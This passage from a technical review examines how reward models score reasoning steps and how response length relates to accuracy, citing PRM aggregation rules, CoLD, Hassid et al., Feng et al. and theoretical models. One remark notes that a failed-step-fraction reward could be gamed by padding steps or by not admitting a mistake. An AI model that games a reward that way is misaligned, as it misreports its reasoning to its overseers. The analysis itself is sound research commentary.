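Selecting the best of many responses makes the effect stronger. With eight 4-step responses and eight 9-step ones, the response with the highest minimum step score would have 4 steps about 90% of the time.

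The effect depends on the ratio between the step counts. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-*N* tests on solutions that averaged between 2.6 and 3.9 steps, depending on the benchmark and the model that wrote them. At that length the effect is modest, since a 3-step response would beat a 4-step one only 57% of the time. But reasoning models can write hundreds of steps, and a 100-step response would beat a 300-step one 75% of the time.

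Real scores aren't spread evenly between 0 and 1, and most steps in a correct response presumably score high, which shrinks the gap in average scores. If scores were spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the expected minimums for 4 and 9 steps would be 0.84 and 0.82. The shorter response would still score higher 9 times in 13, because the lowest of the 13 scores would still be equally likely to fall on any step. M-STAR's top-two rule uses only the order of the responses, so a gap of 0.02 counts as much as a gap of 0.10.

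### How correlation weakens the effect

The key assumption is that step scores are independent, but real step scores are correlated. A standard PRM scores each step given the question and all the earlier steps, and Du and colleagues found that most steps barely change the chance of success. If every step in a response had the same score, the minimum would equal that score regardless of the number of steps, and short responses would have no advantage.

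Zhang and colleagues give an example close to this extreme. A response computes the sequence 1, 3, 7, 15, guesses the general formula 2*n* − 1 (it should be 2ⁿ − 1) and then forces a proof of it. Four of its five steps are wrong, but a standard PRM scored them 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99. With scores this uniform, the number of steps hardly affects the minimum.

However, only correlation within a response has this effect. A hard question may lower the score of every step in all 16 responses, but that cancels out when the PRM ranks responses to the same question. Liu and colleagues noticed that their threshold of 0.2 tended to keep or discard all the responses to a question together. This suggests that scores varied mostly between questions and little among responses to the same one. If so, small errors in the step scores could decide which responses ranked highest, and longer responses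 have more steps where such errors can occur.

Part of the effect doesn't depend on correlation. A standard PRM processes a response from left to right, so adding a step at the end leaves the earlier scores unchanged. The minimum score can therefore fall but not rise. If A ended with a check that divided $8 by 4 groups, even a perfect check could not raise its score.

Anyone with M-STAR's step scores could estimate how much of the result comes from taking the minimum. For each question, they could shuffle the step scores among the correct responses, keep each response's number of steps the same, and select the top two again. The shuffled scores would be unrelated to the steps they were assigned to, so if the new top two were still shorter than the rest, the minimum would be the cause. This test would probably overstate the effect, because shuffling also removes the correlation between scores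 within a response. If the real top two were shorter than the shuffled ones, that would be good evidence that the PRM scored the steps of short responses higher.

### Other ways to combine step scores

The four common aggregation rules treat length differently. The table compares a 4-step response with a 9-step one, first with independent random scores and then with a score of 0.95 for every step.

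| Rule | Expected score, 4 steps | Expected score, 9 steps | How often the 4-step response wins | Every step at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.10 | 69% | Tie at 0.95 |
| Product | 0.063 | 0.002 | 93% | 0.81 against 0.63 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | Tie at 0.95 |
| Last step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | Tie at 0.95 |

The product of the step scores, which Lightman and colleagues used, favours short responses most strongly. If the scores are random, each extra step halves the expected product. This bias remains when the scores are correlated, because every step that scores below 1 lowers the product, even if all the steps are equally good.

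Ranking by mean step score favors neither the shorter nor the longer of two responses, but it favors shorter ones when choosing the best of many. An average of four random scores varies more than an average of nine, so short responses appear more often at both the top and the bottom of the ranking. With eight 4-step responses and eight 9-step responses, a 4-step one would rank first nearly three times in four.

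The last-step rule uses one score per response, so the number of steps doesn't matter. It is of little use once the wrong answers are gone, because the last step of a correct response usually states the right answer. A, B and C would probably get about the same score.

There are still good reasons to use the minimum. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single fatal error should be enough to reject a response. The mean can hide such an error. A response with eight steps scored 0.95 and one scored 0.10 averages 0.86, so it ranks above a response with four sound steps scored 0.85. Zeng and colleagues found that the minimum was better than the mean or the last step's score at identifying correct responses to questions from 14 subjects.

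Those pools included wrong answers, though, and catching a fatal error helps most with those. M-STAR applies the minimum after an answer check has removed the wrong responses, so the minimum has fewer errors to catch but still favors short responses as strongly as before.

### An earlier result with the product

In *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) used the product and also ended up with shorter reasoning. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to train Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on multiple-choice logic puzzles. DPO takes pairs of responses and makes the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one.

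Their baseline used pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. The new version added pairs in which both responses were correct but one had a clearly higher PRM score. At two points in each step, the PRM estimated the probability that enough fresh attempts from there would succeed, and the researchers multiplied these probabilities to get the score. Each step adds two factors, so the score falls quickly as responses get longer. If every factor were 0.95, a 4-step response would score 0.66 and a 9-step one 0.40.

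The extra pairs raised accuracy from 53.1% to 55.5% on LogiQA-v2, the source of the training questions, and from 60.4% to 61.7% on ReClor, another logic benchmark. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 52.8% on grade-school math problems but fell from 16.0% to 15.7% on competition math problems.

Jiao and colleagues then had GPT-4 compare the two trained models' reasoning on 261 questions that both had answered correctly. GPT-4 judged the new model's response more compact in nearly 60% of cases, more reasonable in 52.5% and better overall in 67.8%. These figures are harder to interpret because ties were possible. Without any ties, 52.5% would mean 137 wins against 124, which could easily be chance, but the same figure would be more convincing if there were many ties. The overall preference isn't independent evidence that the reasoning improved, because conciseness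 was one of the qualities GPT-4 had to assess.

Jiao and colleagues examined what a model wrote after training on responses that a PRM had selected, whereas the M-STAR comparison by Liu and colleagues described only the selected responses. The trained model's responses had apparently become more compact, as one would expect if the product had favoured the shorter response in many of the training pairs.

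Jiao and colleagues noticed this effect of multiplying step scores. The PRM's raw scores held steady for about the first 15 steps and then fell sharply, perhaps because the training data contained few solutions that long. The multiplied score fell from the beginning. They considered this useful because it penalises extremely long solutions that may be redundant. But the multiplied score falls with every step that the PRM scores below 1, whether the step is necessary or redundant.

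### Reward models that favour wordier steps

Other evidence seems to point in the opposite direction. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *CoLD* that PRMs tend to give higher scores to wordier steps. The researchers lengthened the steps of existing solutions either by repeating a step's text within that step or by having a DeepSeek model rewrite each step at slightly greater length, with instructions to preserve the meaning, any mistakes and the number of steps. In a manual check of 300 rewritten passages, 95.3% had kept their meaning. The same PRM generally scored the longer versions higher than the originals.

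This is stronger evidence of a length preference than the M-STAR comparison, because the researchers changed the length and kept the reasoning the same. But a rewrite can also make a step clearer or more fluent, and a PRM might reward that.

Zheng and colleagues then tried to remove the preference. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from a step's score for each token in the step. Their full method, CoLD, adds a second, smaller model that learns to predict how much wordiness affects the score, and trains the PRM so that its scores correlate less with step length. For each question, they had the PRM choose among eight solutions and a longer version of each, 16 candidates in all. A response's score was again the lowest of its step scores. These are the results for solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model.

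| Scoring method | MATH500 accuracy | Average tokens | GSM-Plus accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected PRM | 44.8% | 556 | 71.0% | 325 |
| Charge per token only | 44.8% | 495 | 71.5% | 300 |
| Full CoLD | 49.2% | 313 | 73.8% | 203 |

Some of the fall in length is easy to achieve here because every original solution has a longer version. Choosing the original saves tokens and almost always leaves the answer unchanged, so the gain in accuracy must come mainly from better choices between different solutions. This suggests that the PRM's preference for wordy steps had been leading it to choose wrong answers.

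The per-token penalty had a much smaller effect, shortening the chosen responses by about a tenth and leaving accuracy on MATH500 unchanged (though a second table shows it falling to 43.2%). Zheng and colleagues warn that such a penalty may remove useful steps along with redundant ones, and that shorter responses aren't inherently more accurate. For example, with another PRM, EurusPRM-Stage1, and solutions by the weaker MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a version of the correction cut the average length on MATH500 from 324 to 240 tokens, but accuracy fell from 43.2% to 42.0%.

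The preference for wordy steps also appears outside mathematics. When Zheng and colleagues applied the correction to Zeng and colleagues' PRM, it chose shorter and more accurate responses in subjects such as economics, biology and philosophy. Zheng and colleagues also found that a small Qwen2.5 model was more accurate and less wordy after group-relative training with a corrected PRM as the reward than with the uncorrected one.

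### Few steps and long steps

M-STAR's PRM ranked responses with fewer steps higher, and the PRMs that Zheng and colleagues tested scored longer steps higher. These findings are compatible because a response can have fewer but longer steps. Taking the minimum step score favors responses with fewer steps, but this didn't affect Zheng and colleagues' comparison because each solution and its longer version had the same number of steps. Liu and colleagues counted steps and did not compare tokens, so they would count a response with three steps of 60 tokens (180 in total) as shorter than one with five steps of 20 (100 in total).

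The two tendencies can also reinforce each other. Suppose a model writes the same 120 tokens of reasoning as either six short steps or three longer ones. The three-step version has wordier steps and fewer chances of a low score. A PRM that prefers wordy steps and uses the lowest step score as the response's score would probably rank it higher, although the reasoning is identical.

Where a solution is divided into steps can change the step scores. Zhang and colleagues merged some steps, split others and inserted noise in a set of solutions with known errors, then tested how well PRMs could find the first mistake. A standard PRM's F1 score, which combines missed errors with false alarms, fell by 7.5% on average. The drop was modest, but they were not trying to find the most favourable breaks.

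The PRMs could still simply differ. M-STAR's learned from automatic completions of answers about images, while the main PRM in CoLD learned from human labels on text problems. Neither study measured both the number and the length of steps in the same set of chosen responses. A direct test would move only the blank lines in each response and measure how much the scores change.

In the pens example, the blank-line rule can count A as two steps and B as one, as the previous section showed. The minimum and a preference for wordy steps would then both favour B, which would be odd because B contains the remark about dozens.

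## Whether shorter responses are more often correct

The M-STAR comparison included only correct responses. Other researchers have sampled many responses to each question and compared the lengths of the correct and incorrect ones. Very long responses are wrong more often, but the shortest response isn't always the best choice. The share of its reasoning that a model abandons seems to predict errors better than length does. Most of the models in these studies date from the first half of 2025.

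### The shortest of twenty responses

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 responses to each question from four open models. The questions were 90 competition mathematics problems, 30 each from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT February 2025, and the 198 multiple-choice science questions in GPQA-Diamond. For each question, they compared the response with the shortest chain of thought, the one with the longest, and a random one. They left out responses that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens before the reasoning ended, so the longest chains weren't marked wrong just because they were cut off.

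| Model | Longest | Random | Shortest | Tokens, random | Tokens, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 28.9% | 47.7% | 63.4% | 12,270 | 7,083 |
| R1-32B | 37.8% | 55.5% | 60.0% | 11,218 | 5,791 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.7% | 68.9% | 71.1% | 14,685 | 10,109 |
| R1-670B | 58.9% | 78.2% | 83.3% | 18,954 | 12,750 |

These are averages over the three mathematics competitions. The longest response was less accurate than a random one for every model on every benchmark, including GPQA-Diamond. The shortest response's advantage over a random one was less consistent. The next table gives the shortest response's accuracy minus that of a random response, in percentage points.

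| Model | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | +4.0 | +17.9 | +15.4 | +13.7 |
| R1-32B | +2.2 | +8.2 | +6.9 | −1.6 |
| QwQ-32B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −5.6 | +7.5 |
| R1-670B | −0.4 | −0.5 | +0.8 | +15.1 |

Choosing the shortest response lowered accuracy in four of the 16 cells. Each problem in a 30-problem competition is worth 3.3 points, so the largest loss was fewer than two problems. Some of the gains were just as small. Over all 90 mathematics problems, choosing the shortest response gained about 14 problems for LN-Super-49B but only two for QwQ-32B. Nearly all of the gain for R1-670B, the strongest of the four models, came from one competition. The evidence against choosing the longest response is therefore stronger than the evidence for choosing the shortest.

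Hassid and colleagues turned the result into a voting method called short-*m*@*k*. The model starts *k* responses in parallel and stops generating once *m* of them have finished their reasoning. The method returns the most common answer among those *m* and breaks ties by choosing the answer with the shortest chain. Ordinary majority voting requires all *k* responses to finish.

With *m* = 1, the method takes the first response to finish. For LN-Super-49B, this reached 57% accuracy in mathematics with about 60% of the tokens that majority voting needed for the same accuracy. For the other three models, majority voting was more accurate once the token budget was large enough. That threshold ranged from about 45,000 tokens per question for R1-32B to 100,000 for R1-670B. With *m* = 3, the method beat majority voting at every token budget and was up to 33% faster.

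For QwQ-32B, choosing the shortest chain from a larger pool slightly lowered accuracy. If shorter were always better, accuracy should have kept rising as the pool grew. The drop is consistent with the model's very shortest chains sometimes being too short.

### Training on short, long and random chains

Hassid and colleagues also tested whether short chains make better training data. They used QwQ-32B to generate ten responses to each of 1,000 questions. They built one training set from the shortest response to each question, one from the longest and one from a random response, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on each set.

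| Training chains | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Mathematics average | Tokens, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.5% | 68.8% | 59.3% | 40.8% | 56.3% | 17,729 |
| Longest | 63.7% | 67.3% | 58.5% | 42.1% | 56.0% | 18,094 |
| Shortest | 64.8% | 68.3% | 60.2% | 45.2% | 57.9% | 16,706 |

Training on short chains raised the mathematics average by 1.6 points over training on random ones, mostly because of HMMT, and the trained model used 6% fewer tokens. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, short chains brought no gain in mathematics (18.0%, compared with 18.2% for random ones), but GPQA-Diamond accuracy rose from 39.1% to 40.3%.

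The M-STAR study lacked a run trained on the shortest correct responses, and this experiment comes close to one. But Hassid and colleagues describe choosing the chains by length alone. Since QwQ-32B's shorter responses were right somewhat more often, the short set probably contained more correct solutions. The gain at 32 billion parameters could come from those additional correct solutions rather than from brevity.

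### The best rank is not always the shortest

Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, measured accuracy across the whole range of response lengths. They sampled ten responses to each question in GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), sorted each question's responses from shortest to longest, and averaged accuracy across questions at each rank. They tested two models with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepScaler-1.5B-Preview and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

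| Model | Most accurate rank, GSM8K | Most accurate rank, MATH |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | Fourth shortest | Second shortest |
| DeepScaler-1.5B-Preview | Second shortest | Shortest |

The shortest response was the most accurate in only one of the four cases, though it was correct for more than 60% of questions in all four. After accuracy peaked, it tended to fall as responses got longer.

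Part of that fall may be due to the limit of 8,000 tokens per response, which Su and colleagues acknowledge some long responses may have failed by exceeding. On MATH, wrong responses averaged more than 6,000 tokens for both models, so many were probably cut off. The limit doesn't affect the rise before the peak, because short responses are far below it.

Whether the best rank is first or second matters little to someone choosing an answer. It matters more in training, because a simple length penalty keeps favouring shorter responses even after they have become too short. The next section covers theoretical models in which an intermediate length is best.

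### Why pooled averages mislead

A simpler analysis pools the responses to all questions and compares the average length of correct and incorrect ones. On MATH, DeepScaler's correct responses averaged 2,460 tokens and its incorrect ones 6,106, and the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.68. Results like these can arise even if length has nothing to do with correctness.

Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard one ten times each.

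| Question | Correct responses | Wrong responses | Length of each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 1 | 1,000 tokens |
| Hard | 3 | 7 | 8,000 tokens |

The averages over both questions are:

correct: (9 × 1,000 + 3 × 8,000) / 12 = 2,750 tokens

wrong: (1 × 1,000 + 7 × 8,000) / 8 = 7,125 tokens

The pooled correlation between length and correctness is −0.61, close to the real figure for DeepScaler. But all responses to the same question have the same length, so choosing the shortest would not help. The correlation arises because the hard question gets longer responses and more wrong ones.

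Su and colleagues have direct evidence that difficulty lengthens responses. They compared the MATH questions that both models answered correctly all ten times with those that only DeepScaler got right every time. DeepScaler averaged 1,691 tokens on the first group and 2,833 on the second, which was presumably harder. All of its responses in both groups were correct, so mistakes can't explain the extra length.

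Dividing the questions by difficulty reduces the problem. When Hassid and colleagues split the mathematics problems into thirds by each model's success rate, correct responses were still shorter than wrong ones wherever there were wrong ones to compare. On the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond, however, correct responses were as long as wrong ones or slightly longer. R1-32B's correct responses averaged 8,300 tokens and its wrong ones 7,800. This may be because many right answers to multiple-choice questions beyond a model's ability are lucky guesses, and there is no reason for lucky guesses to be shorter than unlucky ones.

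A better solution is to compare responses only with others to the same question. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) subtracted the average length of responses to each question from the length of each response, did the same for correctness, and then calculated the correlation. In the example above, this would make every length zero and the correlation would disappear. But for most of the ten models they tested, shorter responses to the same question were still more often correct. That could be because mistakes lengthen responses rather than because brevity helps.

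### Coding tasks where more steps went with success

Step count can also correlate with correctness in the opposite direction. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, gave six models 100 programming tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, which classes 14 of them as hard. They prompted each model to write its reasoning as numbered steps and collected one response per task. These are the four strongest or most notable rank correlations between step count and success on the hard tasks.

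| Model | Hard tasks solved | Correlation of steps with success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 4 of 14 | +0.79 |
| o3-mini | 5 of 14 | +0.22 |
| QwQ | 4 of 14 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 of 14 | −0.58 |

On the other 86 tasks, the correlations were close to zero for all six models.

The figure for Gemini is about as high as it can be with four successes in 14, so its four solved tasks must have had roughly the four longest chains. If step count were unrelated to success, that would happen about once in 1,000 times. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 rests on only two solved tasks. Two successes would have the two shortest chains by chance once in 91 times, which is weaker evidence when six models are being compared.

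Both figures are also pooled across tasks, since each task has only one response. The tasks that Gemini solved may simply have had more parts to describe.

Successful and failed responses differed less in estimated word count than in step count. Gemini averaged 13.75 steps of 44 words on the hard tasks it solved and 8.1 steps of 67 words on those it failed. Multiplying these averages gives about 610 words for a success and 540 for a failure. QwQ used fewer but longer steps when it succeeded, averaging 4.5 steps of 42 words on successes and 6.2 steps of 30 words on failures, or about 190 words for each. The products are only approximate, but they suggest that much of the difference in step count came from how the models divided their text.

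Xue and colleagues then changed the number of steps. They asked the models to retry failed tasks with 10% to 100% more steps. This sometimes helped, but results did not improve steadily as the number rose. Some of the successes may be luck, since a second attempt can succeed at any length. They also asked for fewer steps on tasks the models had solved. The models could often still solve standard tasks with 10% to 30% fewer steps. On hard tasks, most models began to fail with 10% fewer, a cut of less than one step in a typical chain. In one case, going from seven steps to four removed the parts about reading the input file and writing the output, and the program no longer worked.

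### Questions solved some of the time

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, asked which questions length matters for. They sampled 64 responses to each question in GSM8K and MATH500 from three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. To compare questions fairly, they measured each response's length relative to the correct responses to the same question:

relative length = (length − mean length of correct responses) / standard deviation of those lengths

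A response with a relative length of zero is as long as the average correct one. He and colleagues grouped the questions by how often a model solved them: at most 25% of the time, more than 25% and up to 75%, or more than 75%.

In the middle group, accuracy peaked at a relative length near or slightly below zero, and fell for responses that were much shorter or longer. Length made little difference in the other two groups. Two small Gemma 4 models and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 showed broadly similar patterns, though some were less clear.

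The flat result for easy questions is partly unavoidable. Depending on the model and benchmark, the model answered 72% to 94% of the easy questions correctly all 64 times, and no measure can separate right from wrong responses when none are wrong. Subtracting the easy and hard groups from the totals also leaves only 20 to 82 questions in the middle group, or 2% to 7% of each benchmark. Harder benchmarks would presumably have a larger share of questions in the middle group, which may be why Hassid and colleagues found large differences on competition problems.

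In group-relative training, an outcome reward works mainly on questions the model solves only some of the time. A length penalty also acts on questions the model always solves, where length carries no information about correctness. He et al. propose a length reward that addresses this problem, which a later section covers.

### Abandoned steps as a better predictor

Feng and colleagues suspected that length was a proxy for how much of a chain the model spent on attempts it later gave up. They studied ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini, and several from the Qwen3 and GPT-oss families. They ran each model 16 times on each of 300 competition problems from a set called HARP and the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond.

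Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, converted every chain into a graph. Each reasoning step became a node, with arrows to the later steps that used its result. Claude also marked each node as successful or as part of a failed attempt. The main measure is the failed-step fraction:

failed-step fraction = number of failed nodes / number of all nodes

"Failed" here means that the model abandoned the attempt, not that the step is wrong, so a wrong response can have a failed-step fraction of zero.

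When Feng and colleagues compared responses to the same question, a lower failed-step fraction was associated with higher accuracy for all ten models on both sets of questions. Length and the share of text spent reviewing earlier steps were less consistent predictors. More reviewing was associated with lower accuracy for most models but with higher accuracy for Claude on mathematics. They tested each measure separately, so the results don't show how much the failed-step fraction improves the prediction once length is known.

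Feng and colleagues next used each measure to choose one of 64 responses. On AIME 2025, choosing the response with the lowest failed-step fraction raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 points over a random choice. Choosing the shortest response helped most models, but not GPT-oss-120B. This method tests only whether a measure predicts which responses are correct. The researchers call the results causal evidence, but selection doesn't change any response.

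A repeat on 180 HARP problems produced an exception, with accuracy falling to zero when the researchers chose Qwen's shortest response. They suspect that Qwen's training data included these problems, but that doesn't obviously explain the result, because memorised answers should be short and correct. Another possibility is that the shortest of the 64 chains was often broken, with its reasoning missing or cut off. Whatever the cause, choosing the most extreme value of a proxy can produce much worse results than its average correlation would suggest.

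### Removing a failed attempt

Feng and colleagues tested for a causal effect by editing the chains. They took 80 wrong responses by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by GPT-oss-120B and cut each one off just after a failed attempt. They prepared one version with the attempt left in, one with it removed, and one with it replaced by a short summary. The model then continued each version eight times. The table shows how often it reached the right answer.

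| Model | Failed attempt | Left in | Removed | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the attempt raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. This is good evidence that a failed attempt can mislead a model even after abandoning it. In three of the four rows, replacing the attempt with a summary kept most of the benefit, so the harm in those rows seems to come more from the full text of the attempt than from a mention that it was made.

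The size of the effect probably doesn't apply to all chains, because every edited chain had ended in a wrong answer, so harmful failed attempts are likely to be overrepresented. In a correct chain, a dead end may have helped by ruling out an approach. Feng and colleagues also don't report a comparison in which they removed an equal amount of successful reasoning, which would show how much of the gain came from having less text.

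### What this means for relevance

Relevance scores may not reflect failed attempts at all, because a failed attempt is usually on topic. Suppose a new response to the pens question, E, first multiplies 12 by 2 to get $24, notices that $2 is the price of three pens, drops the attempt, and then follows A's two steps to $8. Jiang and colleagues counted an attempt at the answer as relevant even if it was mistaken, so E would get a full relevance score under their rule.

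The failed-step fraction does separate E from A. One of E's three steps failed, so its fraction is 1/3 (not counting the nodes for the question and the final answer), while A's is zero. But B, C and D also score zero, and D answers $24 without noticing the mistake, so the measure would rank D's wrong answer above E's right one. It works on average for hard problems because models that get them wrong tend to abandon more attempts.

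It would also be easy to exploit as a reward. Adding B's two unnecessary steps to E would lower E's fraction from 1/3 to 1/5, and not admitting the mistake would lower it to zero.

A stricter measure of relevance would count only steps that the final answer depends on, much like Li and colleagues' count of effective steps. Feng and colleagues tested several measures of this kind, including the share of nodes that lie on a path from the question to the answer. They predicted correctness mainly in mathematics, and less well than the failed-step fraction did. One reason may be that a check of the result is often a dead end in the graph, so such a measure would treat a useful check the same as a pointless digression.

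The total number of steps was also a weaker predictor than the failed-step fraction. In mathematics, the shortest path from question to answer tended to be longer in correct responses for nearly all the models. Correct responses therefore tended to have more steps in the argument itself and a smaller share of abandoned steps. Step count includes both kinds of step, so penalizing it would discourage both.

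The human ratings that Xue and colleagues collected suggest a further limit of relevance scores. Three annotators per task marked which steps were essential, and the share of essential steps is close to a relevance score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the highest shares, 96%, but solved only 29% of the standard tasks. QwQ had a share of 92% and solved 40%. The most common fault, which relevance scores can't detect, was missing content, such as a requirement or an unusual input that the model had overlooked. This affected 44.5% of the responses, compared with 33.5% for unnecessary steps and 7.5% for faulty logic.

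## Theory and controlled tests of the best length

When Su and colleagues ranked each question's responses by length, the second or fourth shortest was often the most accurate. A simple trade-off can produce a peak like this. Dividing a problem into more steps makes each step easier but adds more chances to make a mistake. Several research groups have modeled this trade-off mathematically. They mostly agree that an intermediate length is best, but they disagree about what goes wrong in long chains.

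### An illustrative model

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a language model divides a task of *T* small operations, such as additions, equally among *N* steps, and any mistake ruins the answer. Each step has a fixed 0.02 risk of a slip, such as miscopying a number, plus a risk of *c*(*T*/*N*)² from the operations it contains. Doubling the operations in a step quadruples the second risk.

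Over *N* steps the risks add up to 0.02*N* + *cT*²/*N*, and the chance of avoiding every mistake is roughly:

accuracy = exp(−0.02*N* − *cT*²/*N*)

The table starts from *T* = 20 and *c* = 0.005, then doubles the task size or divides *c* by four to represent a more capable model.

| Steps | *T* = 20 | Larger task (*T* = 40) | Abler model (*T* = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
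| 10 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Accuracy peaks where the two risks are equal, at *N* = *T*√(*c*/0.02). The best length is 10 steps for the original task, 20 for the larger one and 5 for the more capable model, so no single target suits all three. On the larger task, a target of 5 steps gives the original model an accuracy of 0.18, compared with 0.45 at 20 steps.

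The peak depends on a step's second risk growing faster than the step's size. If that risk were proportional to size, its total would be the same however the model divided the work, and the fewest steps would always be best.

The model also assumes that every step completes part of the task. But in the pens example, response B's remark about dozens adds a 0.02 risk of error and makes no other step easier, so removing it can only lower the overall risk.

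### The error-accumulation theory

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, derive a similar curve. In the simplest version of their theory, each step involves writing down the right sub-question and then answering it:

accuracy = *α* × [(1 − *T*/*C*) × (1 − *T*/(*NM*))]ᴺ

*T* and *N* mean the same as before, *M* is the model's capability, *C* is the hardest task its training prepared it for, and *α* is a constant. The first bracket is the chance that a sub-question is correct, and the second is the chance that the model answers it correctly.

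If the error rates are small, the logarithm of this accuracy is approximately:

log *α* − *T*/*M* − *NT*/*C* − *T*²/(2*M*²*N*)

The last two terms have the same form as the two risks in the illustrative model. Setting them equal gives a best length of about √(*TC*/2)/*M* steps. Doubling the model's capability halves the best number of steps, and doubling the size of the task raises it by about 41%. In the illustrative model, doubling the task doubled the best number of steps and left two operations per step. But the theory by Wu and colleagues predicts that harder tasks need both more steps and larger ones, because the risk of a wrong sub-question also grows with the task.

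In this simple version, a reliable model gains little from writing more steps. If a step fails 80% of the time, dividing it into two steps that each fail 40% of the time raises success from 20% to 36%. But if the original step fails only 8% of the time, dividing it into two steps that each fail 4% of the time raises success from 92% to 92.2%. Wu and colleagues extend the theory to other error functions, and dividing the work would help more if errors rose faster with step size.

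Their best test uses small GPT-2 models and addition problems. For example, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 contains six additions, which a model can do in six steps of one addition or two steps of three. The researchers trained the models on solutions of several lengths and used a control token to set the number of additions per step. This is close to an ideal experiment on length, because all the solutions to a problem contain the same additions without padding, and the models were trained on every length.

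Accuracy rose and then fell with the number of steps. The most accurate chains were longer for sums with more numbers and shorter for models with more layers. The researchers then trained one model further by reinforcement learning on problems with 24 additions, rewarding only correct answers. The model started with an even mix of lengths and, without a length penalty, came to favour five steps, the most accurate length at 96%.

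The evidence from larger models is weaker. Wu and colleagues took 30 hard competition problems and sampled 60 solutions of varied length to each from Qwen2.5 models, which date from 2024. Accuracy peaked at 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and at 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter one. For the largest model, accuracy was as much as 40 percentage points higher at the best length than at the longest.

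These solutions may differ in more than their length, though. Picking the best of many noisy averages also exaggerates a peak. Suppose 60 solutions to one question are split evenly among 15 lengths, and every solution has a 50% chance of being right regardless of length. Then there is a 62% chance that all four solutions of at least one length are right. Averaging over 30 questions reduces this problem. But the researchers also report, based on 100 individual questions, that harder questions have longer best lengths, and noise affects that result more.

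### What kind of difficulty needs a longer chain

Wu and colleagues measured the difficulty of real questions by how often the model failed. Lee, Rush and Vafa separate two kinds of difficulty in *Critical Thinking* (2025). They describe each task as a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves from one state to another as it reads symbols. For example, to check whether 00110 has an even number of 1s, the machine needs two states, "even" and "odd", and makes five moves.

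The researchers varied the number of moves and the number of states separately in tasks such as following a route or tracking shuffled objects. For each combination, they looked for the critical length, the number of tokens at which a model's answers were most often correct. Across 11 models, the critical length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of moves and 0.23 with the number of states. A task can therefore become more complex without needing a longer chain. But the correlation with the number of states differed greatly between models. It was +0.84 for Qwen2.5-32B and −0.88 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

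The number of moves is close to what *T* represents in the theory, so this result supports the idea that length helps a model carry out a sequence of operations. The results for capability fit the theory less well. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length had longer critical lengths than ordinary instruction-tuned ones, although many of them were at least as capable. This may be partly because a model's accuracy can only peak at a length it writes.

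Lee and colleagues did not set the lengths of the responses, so the peaks they found are correlations. Where possible, they used a sampling temperature of zero, at which a model gives nearly the same response to a problem every time. The differences in length must then come mostly from differences between problems, and some of the long responses may be to harder ones.

Predicting the critical length still helped some models. The researchers estimated it from the numbers of moves and states and kept only answers near that length. Accuracy rose from 83.8% to 87.5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 94.3% to 97.0% for DeepSeek-R1, but stayed at 55.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary questions don't come with a count of moves and states, so the method would be hard to apply to them. The best range of lengths also varies between subject areas, according to *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute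 for LLM Reasoning*.

### Dividing one large choice into small ones

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) explains the peak differently. It treats answering a question as choosing among *K* possible answers, and a chain of thought as a series of smaller choices. In its theory, the error of a choice among *m* options has an upper bound proportional to *m*^(2/*d*), where *d* measures how many independent dimensions the model's internal representation of the text has.

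Suppose there are 4,096 possible answers and *d* is 3, a value the researchers use for illustration. The bounds below omit a small constant that depends on the training data.

| Series of choices | Relative bound on error |
|---|---|
| One among 4,096 | 256 |
| Two among 64 | 32 |
| Three among 16 | 19.0 |
| Four among 8 | 16 |
| Six among 4 | 15.1 |
| Twelve among 2 | 19.0 |

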